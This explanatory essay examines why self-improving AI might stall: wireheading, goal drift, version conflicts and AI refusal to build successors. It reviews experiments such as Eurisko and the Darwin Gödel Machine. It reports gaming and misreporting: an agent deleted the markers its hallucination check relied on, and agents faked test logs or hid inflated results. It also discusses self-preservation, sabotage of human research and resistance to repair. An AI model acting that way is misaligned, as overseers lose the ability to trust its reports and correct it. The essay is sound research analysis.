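A self-improving system might stop getting better even though it could still find and recognize a better successor. It might learn to raise its own reward directly, crash while rewriting itself, or judge a more capable successor too dangerous to build. Most of the work on these possibilities is theoretical and doesn't involve inherited errors. But several of these failures start with a mistaken estimate or a misplaced goal, which an early, unnoticed error could cause.

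### Wireheading

A system wireheads when it raises its own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure. Yampolskiy (2014) compares this to drug use and to counterfeiting, in which people make money without doing the work it is supposed to reward. Yampolskiy (2015) concludes that self-improving optimizers above a certain level of ability will choose to wirehead, though he acknowledges that many disagree.

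Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined which kinds of agent would do this. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that an agent can program to change its observations. A reward-seeking agent would set the box to always show the maximum reward. A goal-seeking agent, which gets credit once its observations show it has reached its goal, would fake those observations if that was quicker. A prediction-seeking agent would make the box show something easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid relying on the box, because the box can't teach it anything about the world outside.

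The reward-seeker's choice depends on how well it is already doing. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent assigns probability P to having a delusion box, and it expects an average reward of r if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). That threshold is about 91% if r is 0.9 and 56% if r is 0.2. A system whose reward depended on how much each generation improved would therefore be more likely to wirehead after reaching a plateau.

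These agents are mathematical idealizations with unlimited computing power, and they value the signal itself, which a trained system might not. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that training tends to produce goals that only correlate with reward, much as natural selection produced people who want food and sex rather than as many descendants as possible. Developers also discard systems that show signs of cheating early in training, although Salib accepts that hidden cheating could survive. Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore seems too general, because whether a system wireheads depends on what it has learned to value. An early generation might settle those values for all later ones.

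Design may also help. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes to keep agents from corrupting the source of their rewards by having them learn models of their own calculations of future value.

A system may keep working after it wireheads. The reward-seeker can fake its reward and still observe everything else, whereas the goal-seeker and prediction-seeker have to stop observing the real world. When Ring and Orseau also allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeker behaved exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because it would receive the maximum reward for as long as its code survived.

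They showed this for a simple case in which the only alternative program was a useless one, so the result doesn't prove that a wireheaded system would refuse an upgrade. But an upgrade couldn't raise its reward, and a botched rewrite could end that reward. Such a system would probably stop improving, except perhaps to protect itself, and would have reason to resist any repair.

### The Simpleton Gambit

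Yampolskiy credits Orseau and Ring with a related problem called the "Simpleton Gambit". LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry describes an agent that can get more reward than it could in any other way, but only by modifying itself so that it can only ever take some default action. An agent that maximizes reward will make this change. If the promised reward is real, the agent gets it, but its developers lose a working system. If the agent has misjudged the situation, it gets very little reward and can no longer change course.

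An early error matters most in the second case. Suppose a system expects 100 units of reward if it carries on as before and 500 if the gambit succeeds. It will take the gambit if it thinks the chance of success is above 20%. If the true chance is 2%, the gambit is worth only 10 units, but a fault that raised the system's estimate to 30% would make it appear to be worth 150. If the fault affected only estimates of very large, unlikely rewards, ordinary tests could miss it for many generations.

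### The procrastination paradox

A system can also fail to improve because it keeps postponing a change. Suppose it has proved that the change would help, and its goal requires only that it make the change eventually. Waiting doesn't conflict with that goal and may be safer, so the system leaves the change to the next generation, which reasons the same way. Because every generation expects a later one to act, none makes the change. Yampolskiy lists this "procrastination paradox" among the obstacles to self-improvement.

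The paradox is part of a wider problem for systems that accept only changes they can prove to be good. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains that such a system can't approve even obviously good changes if it has too little power to reason about its successors, and may approve obviously bad ones if it has too much. Löb's theorem is one source of this problem. In the procrastination case, the system relies too readily on its successor's reasoning, since the successor will use the same reasoning to put off acting.

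The simple version of the paradox disappears if waiting has any disadvantage. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, for example, halves the value of success for every step it waits, so it would not put off a change it could make now. A system with rivals or limited computing resources would also lose by waiting. An early error could bring the problem back by making the planner treat all future dates as equally good. But this plateau should be easier to diagnose than most, because the system would have a list of changes it had approved and never made.

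### The optimization trap

The opposite problem is a system that keeps improving itself and never does anything else. Turchin (2018) calls this the "optimization trap" in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*. The expected gains from self-improvement are so large that the system neglects the task it was improving for. It then either pursues greater capability forever or destroys itself in the attempt.

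Suppose a system can spend each generation either doubling its ability or doing useful work in proportion to its ability. If it has ten generations, it will get the most work done by spending eight or nine of them on improvement. If it has a hundred, it should spend 98 or 99. With no end date, it can always get more done by delaying the work to improve further.

The trap depends on high returns. If each round of improvement added only 5%, another round would be worthwhile only if more than 21 generations remained. A system with a limited lifetime would therefore escape the trap as returns diminished, provided it noticed the decline. If an inherited fault made it overestimate future gains, it could keep trying to improve after reaching a plateau, making no progress and doing no useful work. Turchin adds that a system competing with a rival that isn't improving itself may prefer a small amount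 of optimization, which takes less time and is more predictable.

### Crashes and conflicts between versions

Turchin also discusses halting risks, in which a system stops itself by accident. A program that rewrites the instructions it is running can crash, so rewriting a copy is safer. The system then has to restart from the copy or run both versions at once.

If a system restarts as a new version and that version fails, the old one is no longer running and can't take over. With a 1% chance per generation of a crash it can't recover from, a system would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. If a separate program could detect the crash and restore the previous version, the system would lose only one generation's work. The risk is therefore serious mainly for a system that has no such program, or that has introduced a fault while changing it.

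Running both versions avoids the restart but creates what Turchin calls the parent-child problem. The parent has to test the child and be able to turn it off. The child might resist, perhaps because it is better, or the parent might refuse to shut down when it should. A struggle between them could damage both.

Two versions with the same goal would have little to fight over, but copying a goal's wording doesn't always copy the goal. If the parent wants to maximize its own score and the child inherits that wording, each wants a high score for itself. Salib thinks such goals are likely to be the default, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does itself. An early choice about how to reward the system could therefore cause conflict many generations later, when two capable versions first run side by side.

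### Still running, but with the wrong goal

Some of these failures leave nothing that works, while others leave a capable system pursuing the wrong thing or nothing useful at all.

| Failure | State of the system afterwards | What operators would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Wireheading by a reward-seeker | Works, but serves only its reward signal | Perfect scores and little useful work |
| Simpleton Gambit | Repeats one action | A sudden loss of almost every ability |
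| Procrastination paradox | Works, with its goal intact | Approved changes that it never makes |
| Optimization trap | Works, but only on itself | Heavy use of computing power and no results |
| Failed restart | Doesn't run | A crash |
| Conflict between versions | One, both or neither may still work | Versions that interfere with each other |

A system that no longer runs is easier to deal with than one with damaged goals, because it can't stop its operators from restoring an earlier version. A system with damaged goals may keep its abilities and use them to prevent a repair.

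The harm also depends on how much the system controls when it fails. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different types of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarizes their scheme as separating narrow, young and mature AI, and classifying risks by whether people, AI or both are the agents. The same crash that ends a research project when a system is young could shut down essential services if a mature system runs them.

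### Could an early error disable the safeguards?

A goal-directed system has good reason to avoid most of these outcomes. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that such a system will normally protect its goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if its later versions have different goals. It also has reason to keep backups and to make small changes rather than radical ones.

Goal protection works only under certain conditions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of a change and judges the future by its current utility function. Suppose a system that wants to prove theorems considers changing its goal to counting to ten. It would reject the change if it judged by its current goal, because it would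 prove no more theorems, but it would accept the change if it judged by the new goal, because counting to ten is easy.

An early error could cause a system to judge changes by the wrong goal, or to judge them by the right goal but fail to foresee that a change would affect it. Neither fault would be visible until a change to the goal came up. If the goal then changed, Omohundro's argument would apply to the new goal, and the system would protect it instead of the original.

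Backups would still help, but a system with a damaged goal has no reason to use them. Its operators would have to decide to roll it back and do so themselves, so they would need control over the stored versions.

Turchin expects AI systems to prefer small changes because each one is safer than a large change. But small changes can add up. As a rough illustration, if each generation kept 99% of the previous one's goal, generation 40 would keep only about 67% of the original. The system could prevent this by comparing each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. A preference for small changes would also make it harder to leave a dead end, such as design A in the earlier example.

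An early error could therefore make the system's efforts to protect its goals an obstacle to repair. The error would be less likely to disable every safeguard at once, especially if people kept some of them outside the system.

### A deliberate stop

The system might also stop because it correctly judges that continuing would endanger it. Salib argues that a more capable successor threatens an AI system, just as superintelligent AI threatens people, because nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will share its creator's goals.

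A system might try to solve this by reusing its own reward function to train its successor. Salib replies that the successor could learn a different goal from the same rewards. Suppose developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into paper-clip shapes. It trains a successor on the same rewards, but the successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first system would consider it a failure because the successor doesn't value bending.

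Salib cites an experiment that produced this kind of mistake. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key, in an environment with more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

Whether a system stops depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. In three of the six possible orders, the system learns to align successors before the risk could stop it, so it never pauses. In the other three, it pauses until it can align a successor.

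Salib thinks it by far the most likely that the system will recognize the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and learn alignment last. To recognize the risk, it only has to understand that it has goals and that a successor might have different ones. Improving itself also requires advanced machine-learning skills. Alignment is probably harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than one that is both capable and aligned. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

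People might continue improving the system without its consent, and competition could push reluctant systems to continue too. Salib suggests that AI systems could cooperate to prevent this more easily than people can, perhaps by showing each other their code. They might also sabotage human research by adding bugs or producing false results that lead to dead ends. Such sabotage could look to operators much like an inherited fault.

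The argument covers only systems that pursue goals of their own. Salib excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI. A loop that proposes changes, tests them and keeps the best doesn't require a system to know it has goals. Salib thinks improvement without this awareness would be less reliable than deliberate research, but it could still improve a system a great deal.

### Improvements with little risk to the system's goals

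Even a cautious system could accept some improvements. If it ran the same program on faster hardware, it would get more done without new training that might change its goals. It could also use better tools, such as a more accurate calculator, or run temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task.

Salib accepts that faster hardware is a "relatively limited and low-risk" improvement but doubts it is entirely safe. A system might have to build a chip factory to get the hardware, which would give people a chance to notice and intervene. A very large increase in speed could also change the system's priorities. For example, a human mind running thousands of times faster would find the world almost motionless and might want different things.

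These replies are stronger against enormous increases in speed than against modest ones. A system wouldn't have to build a factory if its developers were already buying faster chips for it. It could also make one small improvement and check whether its goals had changed before deciding whether to make another. This would work only if it could detect such a change, and Salib points out that learned goals are spread across billions of parameters in ways nobody can yet fully read.

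Refusing to improve also has risks for the system. Salib notes that developers tend to stop running a model once they have a better one, so a system that expected to be replaced anyway might prefer to build a successor with roughly similar goals rather than be replaced by one it had no part in designing. Systems with simple goals might also keep improving for longer, if simple goals are easier to pass on intact.

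If low-risk improvements took a system well beyond human ability before running out, the system might refuse to go further. It would then stall much closer to superintelligence than Salib predicts, without any fault in its design.

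## What has happened when AI systems have tried to improve themselves?

No AI system has yet come close enough to superintelligence to face the choice Salib describes. But researchers have been building programs that modify themselves for more than forty years, and many of them soon stopped improving, for reasons including early choices that led to dead ends, evaluators that rewarded the wrong thing, and a lack of skill.

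### Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat completed a program called AM, short for Automated Mathematician. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and used some 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, to look for interesting new ones. AM found numbers, then prime numbers, then the idea that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. After that it found little of interest. Lenat believed this was because its heuristics, which it couldn't change, worked well for sets but poorly for the new concepts.

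His next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could use some of them to improve others. Its best-known success was in a war game called *Traveller*, in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles overnight, and in the morning Lenat looked through the results and steered it away from unpromising ideas. Their fleet won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit.

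In a 1983 paper on Eurisko, Lenat described a heuristic that quickly earned nearly the highest possible rating, although he couldn't at first see why. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could edit any safeguard in the code they had access to, Lenat moved a small part of the program out of their reach. Another heuristic was a rule that all heuristics written by the program were worthless and should be deleted, but luckily it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

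The evaluator was clearly weak, since it credited one heuristic with other rules' successes. Lenat caught the error because he read the heuristic, which was short enough for a person to understand.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown looked for a deeper cause of the stalls. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics, and it created new concepts mainly by making small changes to old ones. A small change to a short Lisp program often produced meaningful mathematics, but this happened less often as the concepts became more complicated and their programs longer. AM's early discoveries had therefore depended on its language as well as its heuristics. Heuristics were even harder to improve this way, because they took long Lisp programs to express. Eurisko divided each heuristic into many small labelled parts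 so that small changes would be meaningful again.

If Lenat and Brown were right, AM stalled because its format was a good choice at first but a bad one later, and its early results gave no warning of this. Eurisko may have stalled for a simpler reason. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum later wrote that it lacked the general knowledge it needed to find useful analogies, which is a limit on ability rather than an inherited fault. Lenat spent most of the rest of his career building a database of such knowledge, called Cyc. These diagnoses are hard to check, because most of what is known about both programs comes from Lenat's own accounts.

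### An archive of coding agents

Many recent self-improving systems leave the underlying language model unchanged and rewrite the program around it, called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model tools and instructions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built one such system, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It tests whether its changes are useful, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would have to prove it.

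The system began with one coding agent, powered by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent as a parent. The parent studied the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then tested the resulting child. Any child that could still edit code went into an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few children were more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive had some chance.

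The best score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose faults OpenAI later documented, rose from 20% to 50%. The new features included finer control over editing and a routine that made several attempts at a task and picked the best. These features also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the tasks with the original agent and 59.5% with the evolved one.

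Zhang and colleagues tested whether the archive mattered by running the system without it, so that each new agent came from the latest version that could still edit code. It did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. This is good evidence for keeping old versions, but weaker evidence about dead ends, because the system without the archive built on its latest version even when that version was worse than the one before. A system that always built on its best version so far might have done better, and that kind of system would get stuck on design A in the earlier example.

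Two ancestors of the best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, so an evaluator that rejected every decline would have ended that agent's line. Part of each decline may have been noise, because the system tested most agents on 60 tasks or fewer. On 60 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

A run on a second benchmark, Polyglot, shows how noise can exaggerate progress. The best agent's score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to produce this kind of overestimate, and a larger test was enough to correct it.

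Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Some agents had claimed to run tests they never ran and had faked logs of the results. The researchers introduced a score that used special markers in the logs to detect such claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions forbade this. As with Eurisko, the system could edit something its evaluator relied on. The researchers noticed because they could read the code, and the archive let them trace the change.

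The experiment ended after 80 rounds, so it doesn't show whether the system had plateaued at 50%. A single run took about two weeks. When the first agent wrote every modification instead, progress slowed much sooner. Later agents were therefore better than the first at improving agents, so the self-improvement was at least partly recursive.

### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues questioned this in 2025 with a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The survey *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes their main finding as a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. A mediocre agent can have stronger descendants than a strong agent does.

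Wang and colleagues' system therefore rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 50% and its three children score 44%, 45% and 46%, while agent B scores 45% and its children score 52%, 55% and 58%. A scores higher than B, but B's clade averages 52.5%, compared with about 46% for A's. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this kind of measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.

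Of these experiments, this one gives the most direct evidence that a self-improving system could choose a dead end without any measurement error. The system could score A and B with perfect accuracy and still develop the wrong one. Rating agents by their clades helps, but only after the system has built some descendants, so it still has to spend resources on lines that look worse. The performance of the first few generations may also be a poor guide to that of the thirtieth.

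Later systems can change more of their own components. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, human-written procedure to generate instructions for each modification. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can edit this procedure too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits such systems with gains across several domains. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluator changes along with the agents, but in separate periods that keep the target reasonably stable.

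Systems that can change their own improvement procedure and evaluator can replace a bad procedure that someone chose at the start. But they can also introduce an error into the procedure or the evaluator, and that error can affect every later change. Lenat instead prevented Eurisko from changing part of itself.

The same review concludes that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve, and that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models often reasoned worse after revising their work without outside feedback. These cases involve nothing passed from one generation to the next, so they are evidence of weak evaluators rather than inherited errors.

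### Research projects that never changed course

A system that redesigns itself also has to do research, which includes deciding when to abandon an idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was given before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to powerful chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers reviewed the results and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

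The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing crashes without help. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own. But both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small and inconclusive experiments, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although it still had about 110 hours before its original deadline.

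Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one. The reviewer made many of the objections that the human experts raised later, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have given the problem to a new copy with no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely did. Both agents ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

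In these projects the AI reviewer gave the right verdict, but the agents did not act on it. Each project reached a dead end without any unnoticed error, so a good evaluator may not be enough to rescue a system from an early wrong choice. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer might have rejected any paper, however good, since neither agent produced a good one for comparison.

Limited skill is also a plausible explanation, because the agents might not have abandoned the stronger ideas if they had run better experiments. The study's coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment or committed too early. A repeat of the data-detection project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

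The sample is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Some of the core researchers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

One part of the project came closer to self-improvement. After some pilot runs, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. A self-improving system that based its changes on so little evidence would adopt many useless ones.

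### Noise reported as progress

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave agents more computing power and a more specific goal (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equal to running one specialized chip for 125 days, to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

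Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method, which seems to be copied from earlier ones, achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training considerably, and accounting for this reduces the figure to 15%.

Both agents reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a high score by chance. As a hypothetical example, if the scores of identical runs had a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs would on average be almost 1.9 points above a typical one. The transcripts show that both agents recognized that the reruns would inflate their results, but Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

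Epoch's researchers caught this and excluded the false gains. In a loop with no outside check, the evaluator would have accepted a useless method and the next generation would have inherited it. If the method also did harm that the lucky scores concealed, it would be a silent error.

Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO, then abandoned it after several experiments gave poor results. SDPO was known to work, so Fable 5.1 had dropped a better design, much as the system in the earlier example drops design B. A faulty implementation may have caused the poor results, in which case limited skill led to the wrong choice.

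METR tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model, a process that human volunteers had already heavily optimized. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

False claims also appear outside AI research. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because the model described work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and also wrote 11 of the 21 that passed the check. It may have favoured its own work, as language-model judges tend to. That is unlikely to explain why so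 many papers failed, though, since some gave figures that contradicted the models' logs.

Checking the work directly can catch many of these errors. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents each wrote a study and shared their code and data. In the first of the 35 participating laboratories, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. AI reviewers that read only the text missed flaws that running the code revealed (*Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, Times Higher Education).

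The agents were much worse at finding new directions. Only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, they tended to produce small variations on existing benchmarks. A self-improving system with these strengths and weaknesses might accumulate few errors but still be unable to find a new approach when its current one stops working.

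### Real gains on measurable tasks

Agents do much better when they can try many changes and a computer can measure the result. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 experiments to find ways to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They could change only the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters during training, and a few related settings. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, the better one by 2%, with 2,930 steps.

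An agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a larger gain from a less optimized starting point. Towards AI reports that the agent took about two days to find some 20 changes that together cut a model's training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. It had found them on a model with half as many layers, so their success on the larger one suggests that they were real improvements and not quirks of the test.

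Agents have also made progress on problems closer to self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by Weco, whose agents outperformed experts at improving the harness of an automated researcher. An outer loop tested each change on separate benchmarks and kept the changes that scored better. They also cite an Anthropic experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which several agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. This is an alignment problem because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents were scored on the trained model's performance and did better than a limited human comparison.

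Independent verification makes a false gain less likely. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrote its own program for fitting circles into a square. For 27 circles, it found an arrangement whose radii add up to 0.023% more than the previous record. A separate program can confirm this gain in a fraction of a second, so the arrangement is valid even if the agent's own program contains a hidden bug.

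Sometimes a stronger model can continue where weaker ones stop. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the fastest existing program, which took 1.98 seconds, so they had to start from an older one that took 2.59 seconds. According to the post's title, Fable 5 got the best result, which would mean the other two stopped because of limited skill, not because the design couldn't be improved further. The title also says Fable 5 engaged in specification gaming, which is satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, so its results need careful checking.

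METR cautions that the problems in AI research benchmarks often differ from those at the frontier. An agent might do well on a textbook problem and still fail to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimized heavily. These successes show that agents can improve parts of the development process, but they come from tasks that already have a good evaluator.

AI companies offer evidence from less artificial work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the increase may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated.

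The agents may also have started to contribute ideas. OpenAI asked researchers about pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. They said people had come up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

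This is real progress, and these agents show no sign of a plateau so far. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Any mistakes that people miss could become silent errors in later models.

### What a closer test would require

None of these experiments involved a system near superintelligence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, which is far below superintelligence.

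The experiments also gave researchers few chances to see an error passed down over many generations. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch did research but didn't build successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine built successors but changed only the code around a fixed language model, so any limit it reached might have come from that model. An AI company's successive models are closer to a long line of descent, but people choose what to keep at every step.

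In most cases, the researchers also had an independent way to judge the results. They could compare an agent's work with an existing human solution, ask experts to review it, or run it again. Someone testing a system far beyond human ability would have fewer options.

Researchers could test the inherited-error idea more directly without building anything close to superintelligence. They could start two copies of a self-improving coding agent, add a subtle fault to one, and run both for many generations with the same computing budget. If the fault made no difference to early scores but the faulty copy repeatedly stopped improving at a lower level, this would show that an early silent error can cause a plateau. They would need many pairs of runs, because even identical copies could plateau at different levels by chance.

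## Why would the failure come near superintelligence and not earlier?

The claim that failure comes just short of superintelligence is the most specific part of the scenario and has the least support. An experiment with paired agents could show that an early silent error stops a self-improving system, but not that it stops the system at that point. Turchin and Denkenberger expected many systems to crash early in their development. Failures would cluster near superintelligence only if the risk were much higher there than at the start.

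### Constant, rising and falling risk

Suppose that reaching superintelligence takes 100 generations and that each one carries a 1% chance of a fatal error. These numbers, like the others in this model, are illustrative. As in the earlier example of failed restarts, about 37% of systems succeed. Of those that fail, about 15% fail in the first ten generations and only about 6% in the last ten, because fewer systems are still running by then. A system that reaches generation 90 has a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence.

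The table compares constant risk with three other patterns that give a similar overall success rate.

| Chance of a fatal error | At generation 1 | At generation 100 | Share of failures in first ten generations | Share of failures in last ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1% | 1% | 15% | 6% |
| Rises in proportion to the generation number | 0.02% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Grows by 10% each generation | 0.0007% | 9% | 0.02% | 50% |
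| Falls in equal steps | 2% | 0.02% | 27% | 0.6% |

Late failure is typical only if the risk of failure rises steeply near the end. If the risk rises in proportion to the generation number, the share of late failures doubles, but 88% of failures still come earlier. For half of them to come in the last ten generations, the risk has to grow by about 10% every generation, which makes it about 12,500 times as high at the end as at the start.

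A looser definition of "near" doesn't change this much. If the 100 generations multiply ability a hundredfold at a steady rate, a system at generation 85 has about half the target ability. If the risk of failure is the same in every generation, only about 9% of failures come after generation 85.

### Faults that wait for greater ability

One argument for late failure is that testing tends to remove the errors that do harm early. If an error does harm at generation 5, the tests at generation 5 will probably reveal it. The surviving errors are those that stay harmless until the system is more capable. For example, a planner that mishandles projects with more than a million steps causes no trouble in a system that never plans more than a thousand.

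A buildup of unnoticed errors would make the risk of failure rise with each generation, but probably not steeply. Suppose every generation introduces the same number of errors, and each error is equally likely to become harmful at any generation from 1 to 100. Tests catch any error that is already harmful when it is introduced, and the rest go unnoticed until they become harmful. An error that becomes harmful at generation 10 could have come from any of nine earlier generations, and one that becomes harmful at generation 100 could have come from any of 99. The risk therefore rises roughly in proportion to the generation number, which puts about 12% of failures in the last ten generations.

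If errors caused harm only in pairs, the risk would rise roughly with the square of the generation number, and the share would be about 18%. The share would be even higher if most hidden errors became harmful only near superintelligence, but there is no obvious reason to expect this.

### When tests and reviewers fall behind

A second argument is that the checks get weaker as the system improves, since people can't reliably test abilities far above their own. Reviewers may also run out of time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to deliberation inside companies. If, for illustration, the first generation took 30 days and each later one took 5% less time than the one before, reviewers who needed a week per generation would start falling behind at generation 30.

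Both problems would raise the risk, but they seem to start too early to explain a failure near the end. Takeoff begins at roughly human level, so people start to run out of tests they can write near its beginning. If the risk were zero for 20 generations and constant after that, with the same overall success rate, only about 8% of failures would come in the last ten generations. If the checks worked until generation 80, the share would be about 38%. They might work that long for tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, but probably not for judgments about which research direction to pursue.

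### The Munchausen obstacle

Yampolskiy suggests that a system could become too complex to understand itself. A squirrel isn't intelligent enough to understand how a squirrel's brain works, and the same may be true at higher levels of intelligence. If each increase in complexity requires exponentially more intelligence to understand, a system that begins with complete knowledge of itself may lose that knowledge as it improves. Yampolskiy calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

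This could explain a late failure, because nothing has to go wrong until the system becomes too complex to understand itself. But the timing depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose a system starts with ten times the intelligence it needs to understand itself, and its intelligence grows by 5% per generation. If the intelligence it needs grows by 8% per generation, it stops understanding itself at generation 82. If the need grows by 10%, this happens at generation 50, and if it grows by 6%, at generation 243, long after the system has become a hundred times as intelligent as at the start.

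Yampolskiy adds the more basic objection that a system would need all its memory to model itself and would have none left to record the result. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They use Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about what programs can compute, to construct a program that obtains its own source code and simulates running it. Self-reference is therefore possible in principle, but the theorem assumes no limit on memory, so a real system could still run short.

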